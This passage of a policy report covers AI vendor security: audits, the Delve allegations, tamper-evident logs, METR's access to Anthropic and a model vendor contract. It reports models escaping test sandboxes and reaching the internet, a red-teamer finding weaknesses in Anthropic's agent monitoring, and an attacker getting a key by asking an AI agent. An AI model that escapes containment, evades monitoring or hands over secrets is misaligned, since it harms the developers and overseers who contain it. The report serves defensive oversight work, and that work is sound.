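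Cloud providers' public terms are mostly written for the customers who send requests. AWS's promises about Bedrock, for example, cover only customers' data. Its public description of the service doesn't establish which AWS staff could reach Anthropic's model weights, who approves their access, or whether Anthropic can inspect the access records.

Developers, who bear the loss, therefore can't rely on the public terms and have to negotiate their own protection with the cloud provider. Outsiders can't tell how well those negotiations went. Large developers bring enough business to make demands, but smaller ones may have to accept standard terms.

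### Banks and defence contractors as models

Two existing regimes affect suppliers in ways that AI law does not. DORA, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It requires them to report major computer incidents, as Mondaq's *The European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance for Serious AI Incidents* notes, and it also regulates their contracts with suppliers.

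DORA requires every financial firm it covers to keep a register of its technology contracts. For important services, the contract must let both the firm and its regulator inspect the supplier. DORA also puts the most critical suppliers under direct European supervision. In November 2025, supervisors named 19 of them, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. The supervisors can request documents, inspect premises and recommend changes. A supplier that obstructs them faces daily penalties of up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. The maximum total is about 0.5 per cent of a year's turnover, or $500 million for a company with $100 billion in annual sales.

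DORA's direct supervision is limited because suppliers face penalties for obstruction but can decline a recommendation if they explain why. National regulators may then, as a last resort, require financial firms to stop using the supplier. Even so, a regulator can inspect AWS to protect a European bank that uses Claude through Bedrock, while Anthropic has no equivalent regulator protecting its weights.

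The Pentagon imposes its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) through its purchasing. A contractor that handles sensitive but unclassified information must meet 110 security requirements and pass the relevant ones down to its subcontractors. One certificate can serve several customers, which would suit companies like Mercor that work for competing developers.

CMMC has moved slowly, however. Its second phase, due on 10 November 2026, was to make certification by an outside assessor a condition of many more contracts. The Pentagon suspended that phase on 13 July, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. Companies that had already paid for an assessment lost some of their advantage over those that had waited. The suspension also removes part of the mechanism that Section 1513 was supposed to use for AI.

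Contractors can still face penalties for false promises. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* describes a steady series of settlements in 2025 between the US Justice Department and companies that had accepted cybersecurity terms without doing the work to comply. The government can recover money here because it was the customer. A developer deceived by its vendor would have to discover the deception and sue for itself.

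### Should vendors have duties of their own?

Contracts leave much of the risk with people who never signed them. Suppose a host earns $20 million a year from a developer and caps its liability at one year's fees, a common arrangement. If the host's carelessness lets a thief copy a model that cost $2 billion to train, the developer recovers at most 1 per cent of that cost. Anyone later harmed by the stolen copy has no contract with the host. The host therefore has too little financial reason to prevent the theft, and the developer might accept the cap to get a lower price.

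Direct duties would also suit vendors that several developers share. Four developers used Irregular, and none of them caught the open internet connection in time. A public inspector could have checked the environments once for all four. The inspector might have missed the fault too, but a regulator can warn every client without worrying about commercial confidentiality between them.

However, it is hard to decide who counts as a vendor. A law that covered every company in the chain behind Mercor's breach would also cover the volunteers and small firms that maintain free software. Even a narrower law could overwhelm the regulator. The experts who drafted the EU code's security chapter assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 developers. If each has 50 vendors, the regulator, which is already short of staff, would have to oversee 250 to 750 more companies, less any overlap.

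Heavy duties could also make testing worse. Independent testers are scarce, and a small firm that had to pay for its own certification might stop testing frontier models. Cloud providers must already comply with several cybersecurity regimes and could reasonably object to more paperwork. A public register of companies that hold weights would also show thieves where to look, so any register should be confidential.

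Another objection is that direct duties on hosts might weaken the developer's sense of responsibility, because the developer may stop asking questions about a host once a regulator has approved it. DORA deals with this by keeping a bank fully responsible for work it outsources, and an AI law could do the same.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues favour letting developers design their safeguards while government bodies check the companies' claims. Their report appeared in November 2026, and some of its contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or California's emergency office, so it is informed by inside knowledge but not disinterested. The same division of labour could extend to vendors. US banking regulators already have legal authority to examine companies that perform certain services for banks, much as if the banks did the work themselves. An AI examiner with similar authority could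 examine both the developer and the company hosting its model weights without regulating every supplier in between.

Such examiners would be most useful at the few companies that hold complete copies of the weights, because nobody can recall a stolen copy. For other vendors, the best first step is probably a duty to notify the developer immediately of any unauthorized access to its weights, restricted models or confidential methods. This would add little work for a careful vendor, and data protection law provides tested wording. It would have helped with the delays at Fireworks and Irregular if those companies had recognized the problem.

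State legislatures could also remove the injury condition for stolen weights, so that the developer would have to pass the warning on. Neither change would help if the vendor never notices the intrusion. Someone would have to examine the vendor's systems and records to find it.

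## Audits: what an independent check can and cannot establish

When a customer asks about security, a vendor usually answers with an auditor's report or a certificate. Such a document is useful if the auditor was independent and did the work. Even then, it covers only the systems the vendor chose to include, and much of it relies on samples from a past period. Accusations in March 2026 that one company had mass-produced audit reports showed how hard it is for customers to tell whether a report reflects a real audit.

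An auditor who can read a vendor's systems directly can examine every account instead of a sample, but that access also makes the auditor a target for thieves. Comparing the vendor's log with a copy held by the developer shows whether someone has altered the vendor's version.

### What a SOC 2 audit examines

SOC 2 is the security audit that American business customers most often request from technology vendors. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets its rules, and only an independent accounting firm may sign the report. The vendor picks and pays the firm. The vendor also decides which systems the audit covers and whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy to security, the only compulsory subject.

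The vendor writes much of the audit report, including a description of its systems, a list of the controls it claims to have and a signed statement that both are accurate. The auditor designs the tests, reports each result and gives an overall opinion.

A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. If a vendor's rule is to close people's accounts within a day of their leaving, the auditor checks that the rule exists and makes sense. A Type 2 report also covers whether the vendor followed the rule over a period, usually three to twelve months. To test this, the auditor picks some names from the list of people who left and checks when the vendor closed their accounts.

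If one account that should have been closed stayed open, the audit report lists an exception. A few exceptions may not change the auditor's overall opinion, so a customer who reads only the opinion can miss them. Some controls, such as a plan for handling break-ins, also go untested if nothing triggers them during the audit period.

A developer should first check what an audit covers. A hosting company could get a clean report on its public service while leaving out its development machines, where intruders found customer data in the second breach at Fireworks. Many reports also leave out sub-vendors' controls.

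ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. To be certified, a company must assess its risks, choose controls, and justify leaving out any of the 93 controls the standard lists.

| | SOC 2 Type 2 | ISO 27001 |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues it | An accounting firm | A certification body, which should itself have accreditation |
| What the auditor judges | Whether the listed controls worked | Whether the company manages its security risks systematically |
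| Time covered | A past period | Three years, with yearly check-up audits |
| What the customer receives | A long, confidential report with tests and exceptions | A short certificate that states the scope |
| Who sets the scope and pays | The audited company | The audited company |

For a developer, the Type 2 report is usually more informative because it shows what the auditor tested and what went wrong. The ISO certificate is better evidence that somebody at the vendor is responsible for security and reviews it regularly. Neither framework has specific rules for model weights, so a developer that wants an auditor to test its vendor's weight controls has to write that into the contract.

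### The accusations against Delve

Delve is an American company that sells software to prepare clients for these audits. In March 2026 an employee of a former client, writing in *Delve* under the pseudonym deepdelver, accused the company of writing the auditors' conclusions itself and using audit firms that signed them without checking.

The main evidence is a set of reports that Delve left accessible through a public spreadsheet. Of the 494 SOC 2 reports, 493 contained the same sentence about security software. This is weak evidence, since companies often start from a template when they describe their systems. The 259 Type 2 reports are harder to explain. Every one contained a sentence, with the same word missing, stating that the auditor could not test the response to security incidents because there had been none. All 259 also reported that no key roles had changed and no customer had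 left.

If each of the 259 companies had even a 5 per cent chance of a change in a key role, the chance that none had one would be about 1 in 590,000. Some reports also contained the test results and the auditor's verdict before the client had supplied a description of its company.

The author alleges from first-hand experience that Delve recorded training, background checks and laptop security as complete for employees who had done none of them. Delve also offered the company a public page listing security measures before the company had done any work.

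When the accusations first circulated by email around the new year, Delve's chief executive told clients that the claims were false and that there was "no impact to the validity of your audit report". Delve also wrote that no two of its reports were the same, but according to deepdelver, the reports differed only in a signature, a short company description, a network diagram and a staff chart.

Delve's best defence is its chief executive's statement that the leaked files were drafts. Ready-made conclusions in a draft do no harm if an auditor later runs the tests and replaces them. The auditors' working papers would show whether this happened. Without them, the leak is strong evidence that the drafts came from a template, but weaker evidence that auditors signed without checking. The main witness is also an unhappy customer, who says their own company adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate.

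Whoever is right, companies that relied on these reports could not have settled the question by reading one, because each looked normal on its own. The pattern appeared only when someone compared hundreds. The low price might have been a clue. Delve offered the author's company SOC 2, ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test, in which hired hackers look for weaknesses, for $6,000 in total. That would have left at most $30 an hour for the testers.

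According to deepdelver, many large customers never looked at the report. Others asked for the penetration test and the latest risk assessment, which caused trouble for the company because it had no real ones. A developer can ask its vendors for the same documents, which takes little effort.

The case says much less about SOC 2 in general, because nearly all the reports came through one company and two audit firms.

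### Would an honest audit have caught the LiteLLM attack?

After attackers poisoned its software, LiteLLM also announced that it would recertify its security under SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 with Vanta, another compliance company, and look for independent auditors (Dholakia, *LiteLLM + Vanta*). The announcement mentions neither Delve nor the attack, so it is not an admission that the earlier certification was faulty.

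Even an excellent audit might have missed the March compromise. The scanner that stole LiteLLM's publishing keys had been malicious for only five days when the attackers used the keys, and a Type 2 report covers a period that ended before the customer reads it. An auditor could have noticed the underlying weaknesses, which were permanent keys and a scanner with access to them. But the SOC 2 criteria are general and don't require short-lived publishing keys, so an auditor would normally test for them only if LiteLLM had listed them among its controls.

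The October attack began with a single key that LiteLLM had marked for cancellation but never cancelled. Auditors look for this kind of mistake, but they could have caught it only if their sample included that key. If LiteLLM had marked 200 keys for cancellation that year, a random sample of 25 would have had a one in eight chance of including it.

### What a sample of 25 can miss

Suppose that 2 per cent of a vendor's open accounts should have been closed. A careful auditor who checks 25 accounts at random has about a 60 per cent chance (0.98 to the 25th power) of finding them all in order and truthfully reporting no exceptions. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one bad account, the auditor needs a sample of about 149.

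| Share of accounts that should be closed | Chance that a sample of 25 misses them all | Sample needed for 95% confidence of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 29 |
| 2% | 60% | 149 |
| 0.5% | 88% | 598 |

Small samples therefore work well for finding widespread neglect but can easily miss the odd forgotten account. If an auditor samples 25 accounts and finds no problems, they can say with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 11 per cent of all accounts should have been closed. A vendor with 500 accounts could still have about 55 of these, any one of which could be enough for a thief to get in.

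The table assumes a very large number of accounts. If the vendor has 500, of which 10 are bad, a sample of 129 is enough. But there is little reason to sample, because a program can compare the full lists of people who have left and active accounts and find all ten. Auditors still need samples for checks that require judgement, such as whether a person's permissions are excessive. They should then start with the accounts that have access to the most valuable systems, instead of picking at random.

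Checking every record works only if the set of records is complete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company searched roughly 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which its models had reached the real internet. It found three incidents. In August, while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit evaluator, the company noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

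An auditor should therefore ask how the vendor compiled a list before testing the items on it. The episode also suggests that preparing evidence for an outsider can uncover mistakes before the outsider reads any of it.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The accounting rules forbid auditors from judging controls they run themselves and require independence in appearance as well as in fact. But they allow the vendor to choose and pay its auditor, so an auditor that reports many exceptions may lose the client to one that reports fewer.

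The best evidence on how much an auditor's independence matters comes from pollution control. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally picked and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In a two-year experiment, economists including Esther Duflo assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they visited cut their pollution.

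The experiment studied factories, so its results may not apply to AI vendors. It also changed several things at once, so it does not show which change helped most. But a developer could make all of the changes at modest cost. It could choose the auditor for each vendor, pay a fixed fee whatever the result, and have a second firm repeat a few of the tests. Developers that use the same vendor could share the cost.

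A developer that pays the auditor may prefer not to learn in writing that a vendor it depends on is insecure, especially if the law would then oblige it to act. An auditor who reports to the developer and a regulator at the same time is harder for the developer or the vendor to influence.

### Logs that the vendor cannot rewrite

An auditor who relies on screenshots sees only what the vendor chose to show. Read-only access lets the auditor check current permissions and settings directly, but the auditor also needs logs to find out what happened last month. Logs are poor evidence if the vendor's administrators, or an intruder with their privileges, can edit them.

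Hash chaining makes edits to a log detectable. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a piece of data, and in a chain each code depends on the new entry and the code before it. In a toy version, the chain starts with 10. For each entry, the program multiplies the previous code by 7, adds the number of files someone copied and keeps the last two digits.

| Entry | Files copied | Code | Files copied, altered log | Code, altered log |
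|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 73 | 3 | 73 |
| 2 | 950 | 61 | 5 | 16 |
| 3 | 2 | 29 | 2 | 14 |

An intruder who copied 950 files changes the second entry from 950 to 5. The later codes no longer match, so the intruder recalculates them to make the altered log look consistent. But if the vendor had already sent the last code, 29, to the developer, the developer can see that the log now ends in 14. In this toy version, the intruder could have avoided detection by writing 50 instead, because 50 and 950 both produce the code 61. Real hashes are about 78 digits long, and nobody knows a practical way to find a false entry that produces the same code.

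The intruder can still rewrite any entry logged after the vendor last sent a code, so sending one every few minutes is much better than sending one each night. The chain also doesn't show whether an entry was true when the system wrote it. A perfect chain would have preserved the misleading entries that LiteLLM's intruder probably created in October.

A code shows only that someone changed the log. To learn what the original said, the developer needs a full copy. The vendor's systems should send that copy as events happen and should be unable to delete it. Some vendors will object because their logs also describe their work for the developer's competitors. They can separate the logs by client or send them to a third company that releases them only for an investigation. Hiding a theft would then usually require break-ins at two companies.

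Where a chip must prove what it is running (attestation) before it receives the weights, the developer's key server can record every machine that got the decryption key. An auditor can compare these records with the list of approved machines. An unknown machine in the records needs immediate investigation. A perfect match doesn't rule out theft, because thieves can forge attestations.

### Planted accounts and surprise attacks

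A developer can also test a vendor's compliance with its rules before anything goes wrong. It can arrange with one manager at the vendor to add ten invented employees to the staff system, announce that they have left, and see how long their accounts stay open. A vendor that overlooks one leaver in five has only an 11 per cent chance of closing all ten accounts. One that overlooks one in fifty has an 82 per cent chance, so the test mostly catches careless vendors. It also measures how quickly the vendor closes accounts, which a yearly sample can easily miss.

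A developer can test detection with decoy credentials, which are keys that open nothing valuable, left where an intruder would look. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use one, so any attempt alerts the developer. If a customer of Fireworks had stored a decoy among its real keys and the October intruder had tried it, that customer could have learned of the theft without waiting for Fireworks. An intruder who never uses the stolen keys would not trigger an alert.

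Unannounced intrusion tests are more demanding. The developer hires a team to reach a particular target, such as a file of meaningless numbers stored just like real weights. The only vendor staff who know about the test are the few who must be able to stop it. The test shows whether the attackers got in and whether anyone noticed. Permission for the test must cover any sub-vendor whose machines the team might touch, and someone has to check the test's boundaries beforehand, as the accidents at Irregular showed.

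Such tests find weaknesses that a review of paperwork does not. A METR employee spent three weeks in February and March 2026 trying to defeat the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. When a test team fails, the result is harder to interpret, because one person's failure over three weeks is weak evidence that a government would fail over two years.

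### What METR could see and what it could publish

The most ambitious outside checks in AI have examined a developer, not its vendors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic wrote that evaluators need expertise and independence, and should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto publication of the team's conclusions.

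METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's reports with less access. When it reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read five passages left out of the public version and assessed whether the cuts were justified. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no", an error that an outside reader of the published summary could not have found.

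The October review shows most clearly why access matters. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They were less confident in Anthropic's safeguards. Examples Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

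Anthropic could have vetoed that review or removed parts of it, but did neither. In the next review, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know how much they have to take on trust.

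The same problem affects summaries that a company writes about itself. Anthropic's public August report put the AI speed-up of its research at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version had a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. Both versions can be accurate, but they leave different impressions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

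A vendor that shows its customers only a summary of an audit can create the same kind of gap. The developer should get the full report, or at least the auditor's statement of what the summary leaves out.

### Proposals for grading audits

An audit can mean a week of reading policies or a year of work inside the company. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and colleagues proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" to distinguish between such audits of frontier developers. The levels range from an audit of limited length and access to continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A similar scale for vendors would let a developer demand a higher level from a company that hosts the developer's model weights than from one that provides its website analytics.

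An audit grade means little unless the company has made a definite claim that the auditor can check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 developers' published safety policies against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. It found many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether the company had kept them. It examined only documents, so some companies may do more or less than they promise.

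Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that people are talking about auditing before the science is ready, because there is no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. This is a serious problem for METR's work at Anthropic, since whether a model would deceive its makers is an open research question. It is a much smaller problem for vendor security, where a good log will show whether a vendor cancelled a key on 27 May.

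Critics also doubt that the available auditors are independent enough. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that similar ties would disqualify an accountant, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

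METR has repeatedly published criticism of Anthropic, which a captured auditor would probably have softened. In October, for example, it found that the company's report was "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". But METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, and its access depends on Anthropic's continued consent. An auditor that a developer sends to a vendor can be in a stronger position, because the contract can give the auditor a right of entry and let the developer end the contract if the vendor refuses.

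Qualified auditors are also scarce. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California will need a stronger system of evaluators to make its AI law work. If every developer demanded in-depth audits of 50 vendors at once, much of the work would probably go to firms that know little about AI or that sign off quickly.

### The auditor as another vendor with access

An auditor who can read a vendor's systems and logs is one more company for thieves to attack. The undisputed part of the Delve case supports this objection. Delve acknowledged that human error had exposed a document with links to clients' draft reports, and according to deepdelver those reports contained signatures and confidential diagrams of the clients' systems. An audit report on a company that hosts frontier model weights would be far more useful to an intruder. Security expertise does not guarantee safety either, as Irregular's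 clients found out.

An audit makes a developer's weights safer only if it reduces the host's risk of losing them by more than the auditor adds. In an invented example, a host has a 5 per cent chance per year of losing the weights, and an audit lowers it to 3 per cent. If the auditor has a separate 1 per cent chance of leaking something that lets thieves take them, the total is about 4 per cent, which is still an improvement. If the auditor is as careless as the audited host, with a 3 per cent chance of its own, the total is nearly 6 per cent, and the developer would have been safer without the audit.

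Developers can limit the risk that an auditor adds. An auditor needs to see who can open the weights but doesn't need to open them. The auditor can do most of the work on the vendor's premises, on machines that don't allow the auditor to copy data, with credentials that expire when the visit ends. The vendor and the developer should both log what the auditor does. The list of unfixed weaknesses needs the most protection, and the auditor can leave it with the vendor and take away only the conclusions.

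These precautions make it harder for an auditor to prove later what the evidence was, because the auditor takes nothing away. The vendor can solve this by sealing a copy of the evidence and giving the auditor its hash, which would reveal any later change. The developer can also plant decoy credentials in the files the auditor reads, so that an alarm goes off if a thief tries to use them.

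## A vendor agreement worked through and set against the incidents

Most vendor duties come from private contracts, and an auditor usually tests only what the contract requires or the vendor has promised, so the contract's wording matters. The agreement below is an invented example. Its deadlines and head counts are judgement calls, and a developer with different vendors would choose others.

If the vendors in the 2026 incidents had followed the agreement, three inexpensive terms would probably have helped most: installing only fixed versions of software, checking each person's permission for each model, and testing a sandbox for internet access before using it. Several stricter credential rules would have made no difference in some of the incidents, and too little is public about others to judge.

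### Terms for three vendors

The first vendor employs 400 people who write and rate training data. The second is an evaluation firm whose 12 testers measure an unreleased model's hacking ability through the developer's endpoint. The third is a cloud provider that stores the weights and runs the model for the developer's researchers.

| Term | Data contractor | Evaluation firm | Cloud provider |
|---|---|---|---|
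| Isolated environment | A browser workspace for this developer only, with no downloads | No outgoing connections except to the developer's endpoint | Machines no other customer uses, with a cap on outgoing data |
| Named users | A list of names and projects, updated within 24 hours | Separate approval of each tester for each model | At most 20 people, two of them present for any work on the weights |
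| Logging | Files opened and exported | Every request and every attempted connection | Every reading of the weights and every release of a decryption key |
| First notice of a suspected incident | 24 hours, or 4 if it involves credentials | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Cut-off drill | Twice a year, finished within an hour | Before each new model, finished within 15 minutes | Twice a year, one site at a time, finished within an hour |
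| Deletion | 30 days after the developer accepts the work | 30 days after the final report, except for a sealed copy | Decryption keys within an hour of the order, all copies within 7 days |
| Sub-vendors | Full list, fixed software versions, 15 days for the developer to object to a new one | None without written consent | None with access to the weights |
| Inspection | One planned visit and one surprise test a year | A check by the developer before every test | An independent examiner twice a year |

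All three vendors send their logs within five minutes to a system they can't edit.

The contractor's staff see training data in a browser window, while the files stay on the developer's machines. A stolen laptop therefore holds no copy of the data, although a worker can still photograph the screen. The 24-hour rule for the list of names comes from a real contract, OpenAI's *Professional Services Security Measures*, which applies it to subcontractors and also requires them to confirm periodically that the list is accurate.

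The isolation requirement for the evaluation firm is harder to settle. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and compromised four services. Security executives then said in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) that such tests need a true air gap, with no physical connection to the internet. But a tester without any connection needs its own copy of the weights, and a small firm is poorly equipped to protect one. If a model might escape through the single open connection, the developer can run the test on its own isolated network and have the testers work on site.

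Some tests also lose their value without internet access. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* points out that real attackers use the internet, so a simulation without it is less realistic. For these tests, the agreement would allow access to a short list of outside addresses and require that someone watch the run and be able to stop it. The evaluation firm would also agree to security monitoring by developer staff who have no stake in the model's results.

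### Logins, keys and tokens

In a typical phishing attack, an employee types a password and a code from their phone into a fake login page, and the attacker enters both on the real page seconds later. A hardware key or passkey prevents this. When the employee registers, the device creates two linked keys and gives the website only the public one. At each login, the website sends a random number and the device signs it together with the address of the page, so a signature made for the fake address does not work at the real one.

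Phishing-resistant login protects only the login itself. In April 2026, an intruder broke into the web company Vercel through Context.ai, an AI tool that a Vercel employee used. RH-ISAC's *Vercel Discloses Unauthorized Access to Internal Systems; ShinyHunters Claims Responsibility* attributes the break-in to a hijacked OAuth token, which gives access without a new login. The agreement therefore bars vendors' staff from connecting outside applications to their work accounts without approval.

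Vercel's way of storing secrets seems to have limited the loss. According to The Hacker News (2026), the company encrypted settings marked "sensitive" so that nobody could read them back, and it found no evidence that the intruder had obtained them. The intruder did reach settings that weren't marked. A vendor should treat every secret as sensitive by default, because people forget to mark them.

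A device-bound key, unlike an ordinary API key, stays inside a security chip, which signs requests but never releases the key. A thief who copies every file on the computer can't use the key elsewhere, but an intruder who controls the computer can use the chip to sign requests.

Federated identity removes the need to give a vendor permanent keys at all:

1. A tester logs in to their employer's identity system with a hardware key.
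2. That system signs a statement of who the tester is.
3. The developer's system checks the signature and looks for the tester on its list for the requested model.
4. If the name is there, the system issues a token that opens only that model and expires after an hour.

Programs can get tokens in a similar way, with the cloud provider vouching for the machine they run on. If the vendor closes someone's account, that person can't get another token. The developer can also stop accepting the vendor's statements, which cuts off everyone at once. An intruder who takes over the vendor's identity system could impersonate any of its staff but could not add a name to the developer's list.

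Network restrictions make a credential work only from approved addresses, such as the vendor's office or servers, so they don't stop an intruder who is already inside the vendor's network.

Departing workers are a bigger problem for the contractor than for the other two firms. Suppose 120 of its 400 workers leave in a year. If a review every three months closes their accounts, each account stays open for an average of about 45 days after its user leaves, or a combined 5,400 days. If the staff system automatically closes each account within an hour, the total is at most five days. Part-time specialists often stop working without formally leaving, so accounts should also lapse after two weeks without use. The Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) lists removing inactive accounts as an essential practice against vendor breaches.

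### Why alerts miss valid credentials

In March 2026, an attacker spent three weeks using an API key stolen from the evaluator METR before anyone stopped it. A researcher had put AI agents on a personal cloud machine behind a Google login, and a fault in the app silently turned the login off. METR (2026) reports that the attacker got the key by asking one of the agents for it. The stolen usage was worth about $600,000, although the model developer had given METR the credits for free.

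METR's staff were used to very heavy usage and strange error messages, since large tests produce both. Because the credits were free, no budget ran out, and METR had no way to set a spending limit on that key. Only the company that issues a key can offer such a limit, so the agreement should require the developer to provide one.

The key gave access only to public models. METR keeps the credentials for unreleased models separate, and the researcher had none of them. This is good evidence for separating keys by how much damage they could do. But separation depends on people sorting things correctly. In May, METR found that it had accidentally put some sensitive test records in a database meant for less sensitive ones, where a bug could have exposed them. It believes no attacker got them.

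Alerts are particularly difficult for evaluation firms because the model is supposed to behave like an attacker. Irregular reports that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps. If a monitor wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of ordinary simulations, staff would have to check at least 100 false alarms for every real incident. A simpler alarm would flag any successful connection to an outside address from a sandbox that should be closed. Any such connection is a fault, so staff don't have to judge the model's behaviour.

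### What a one-hour token changes

A credential stolen at a random point in its life has, on average, half of that life left. That is about six months for a one-year key and 30 minutes for a one-hour token, so the key stays useful nearly 9,000 times as long. Greig reports that Google's incident responders have seen thieves run up more than $100,000 of charges in a day on stolen model access. At that rate, 30 minutes of access costs the victim about $2,000.

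This comparison assumes that the thief steals one token and leaves. An intruder who stays on the machine can request a new token whenever the old one expires. METR's attacker had added an SSH key, which allows remote login, and could have returned for more tokens. Over three weeks, 504 one-hour tokens would have been as useful as one permanent key. The 30 minutes start only when someone stops the intruder from getting new tokens.

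The agreement can require people to touch their hardware key each morning before the system issues them any tokens that day. Programs that run overnight can't do this, so their machines should be rebuilt from a clean copy every day. Rebuilding removes any login an intruder has added, but the intruder can return if the original weakness is still there.

Half an hour is also long enough to steal a model, since copying 2 terabytes of weights takes about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, a plausible speed inside a data centre. With a cap of 1 megabit per second, the thief would get 225 megabytes in half an hour, about 0.01 per cent of the file. For the cloud provider, the cap therefore matters much more than the token's lifetime.

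### Notice within hours

OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* require suppliers to give written notice within 48 hours of learning of an actual or suspected incident. The dates of the Uber breach suggest that 48 hours is too long when credentials are stolen. The intruder opened Uber's data one day after Fireworks, very probably Uber's provider, discovered the misuse, so a vendor could have met the deadline and still been too late. Notice within four hours would probably have come in time.

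A notice this early can't contain much. The vendor phones every client whose credentials the intruder might have reached, tells them which credentials to revoke, and sends details later.

An organisation can contain an incident quickly and still be slow to report it. The UK AI Security Institute detected unauthorised activity by models under test on 28 July and contained it within about an hour. It told OpenAI on 3 August, six days later, according to OpenAI (2026). The institute may have needed time to work out which developer's model had done what, but a first notice does not need to wait until that work is finished.

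A reporting deadline has no effect until the vendor notices an incident. Irregular's account suggests that its monitoring missed the incidents in May. If so, a four-hour rule would not have revealed them. Sending the connection log to the developer gives it a chance to notice incidents the vendor misses.

### Cut-off drills and deletion

In a drill, the developer cancels all of a vendor's access and checks what still works. This reveals forgotten keys that still work and services that fail because nobody knew they depended on the vendor. At the cloud provider, the developer first refuses to release the decryption key. Machines already running the model still hold the weights in memory, so the drill continues until they have restarted and failed to load the model.

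Cutting off a data contractor also cuts off its workers' pay. After the Mercor breach, people on Meta projects reportedly could not log hours during Meta's pause (GRC Report, *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor as Breach Sends a Chill*). If the 400 workers in the example each work 20 hours a week at $40 an hour, a one-week pause costs them $320,000 in total. The developer should pay for scheduled hours during drills and during the first two weeks of a real cut-off. Otherwise the contractor has a strong reason to delay reporting a suspicion.

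Deletion would have reduced the loss at Mercor if the attackers' description of the data is accurate. The Next Web (2026) reports that the data may include the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 current and former contractors and customers. A company has to keep some tax and payroll records, but it seldom needs the interview video of someone who left a year ago.

Evaluators need a different deletion rule, because strict deletion after 30 days could have destroyed the May test records before anyone searched them in July. The agreement therefore has a third company keep a sealed copy of their test records for a year. Irregular itself recommends agreeing in advance on how to share such records.

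For the cloud provider, destroying the decryption keys makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once, including backups nobody listed. It does not affect a copy a thief has already decrypted.

### Sub-vendors that can't meet the terms

The contractor's 15-day period for objections matches the one in Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum*, under which customers who stay silent are treated as having agreed to a new sub-vendor. That rule is reasonable for routine services, but silence should count as refusal for anything that involves an unreleased model or the weights. OpenAI's *Supplier Code of Conduct* (2026) extends to subcontractors and the companies below them, but a developer can't determine from a general code whether a particular sub-vendor can comply.

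Some cloud companies don't offer the logs a vendor would need to meet the logging term. Scott Piper, a researcher at Wiz, compared the storage services of six smaller cloud companies. According to the newsletter tl;dr sec, only two offered logs of access to stored data, and only three let customers limit a key to reading or to one storage area. A vendor using one of the four services without logs could not meet the logging term. The developer should ask for a sample log before signing.

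### The terms against four incidents

The table assumes each vendor had followed the term before its incident. "Revealed" means someone would probably have noticed the problem sooner, and "unclear" means there are too few public facts to judge.

| Control | Mercor | Mythos | Irregular | Fireworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated environment | Limited | Unclear | Prevented | Limited |
| Permission for each person, model and client | Unclear | Prevented | Nothing | Limited |
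| Phishing-resistant login | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Unclear |
| Device-bound keys | Unclear | Unclear | Nothing | Unclear |
| One-hour tokens | Unclear | Nothing | Nothing | Limited |
| Network restrictions on keys | Unclear | Unclear | Nothing | Unclear |
| Automatic removal of leavers | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Unclear |
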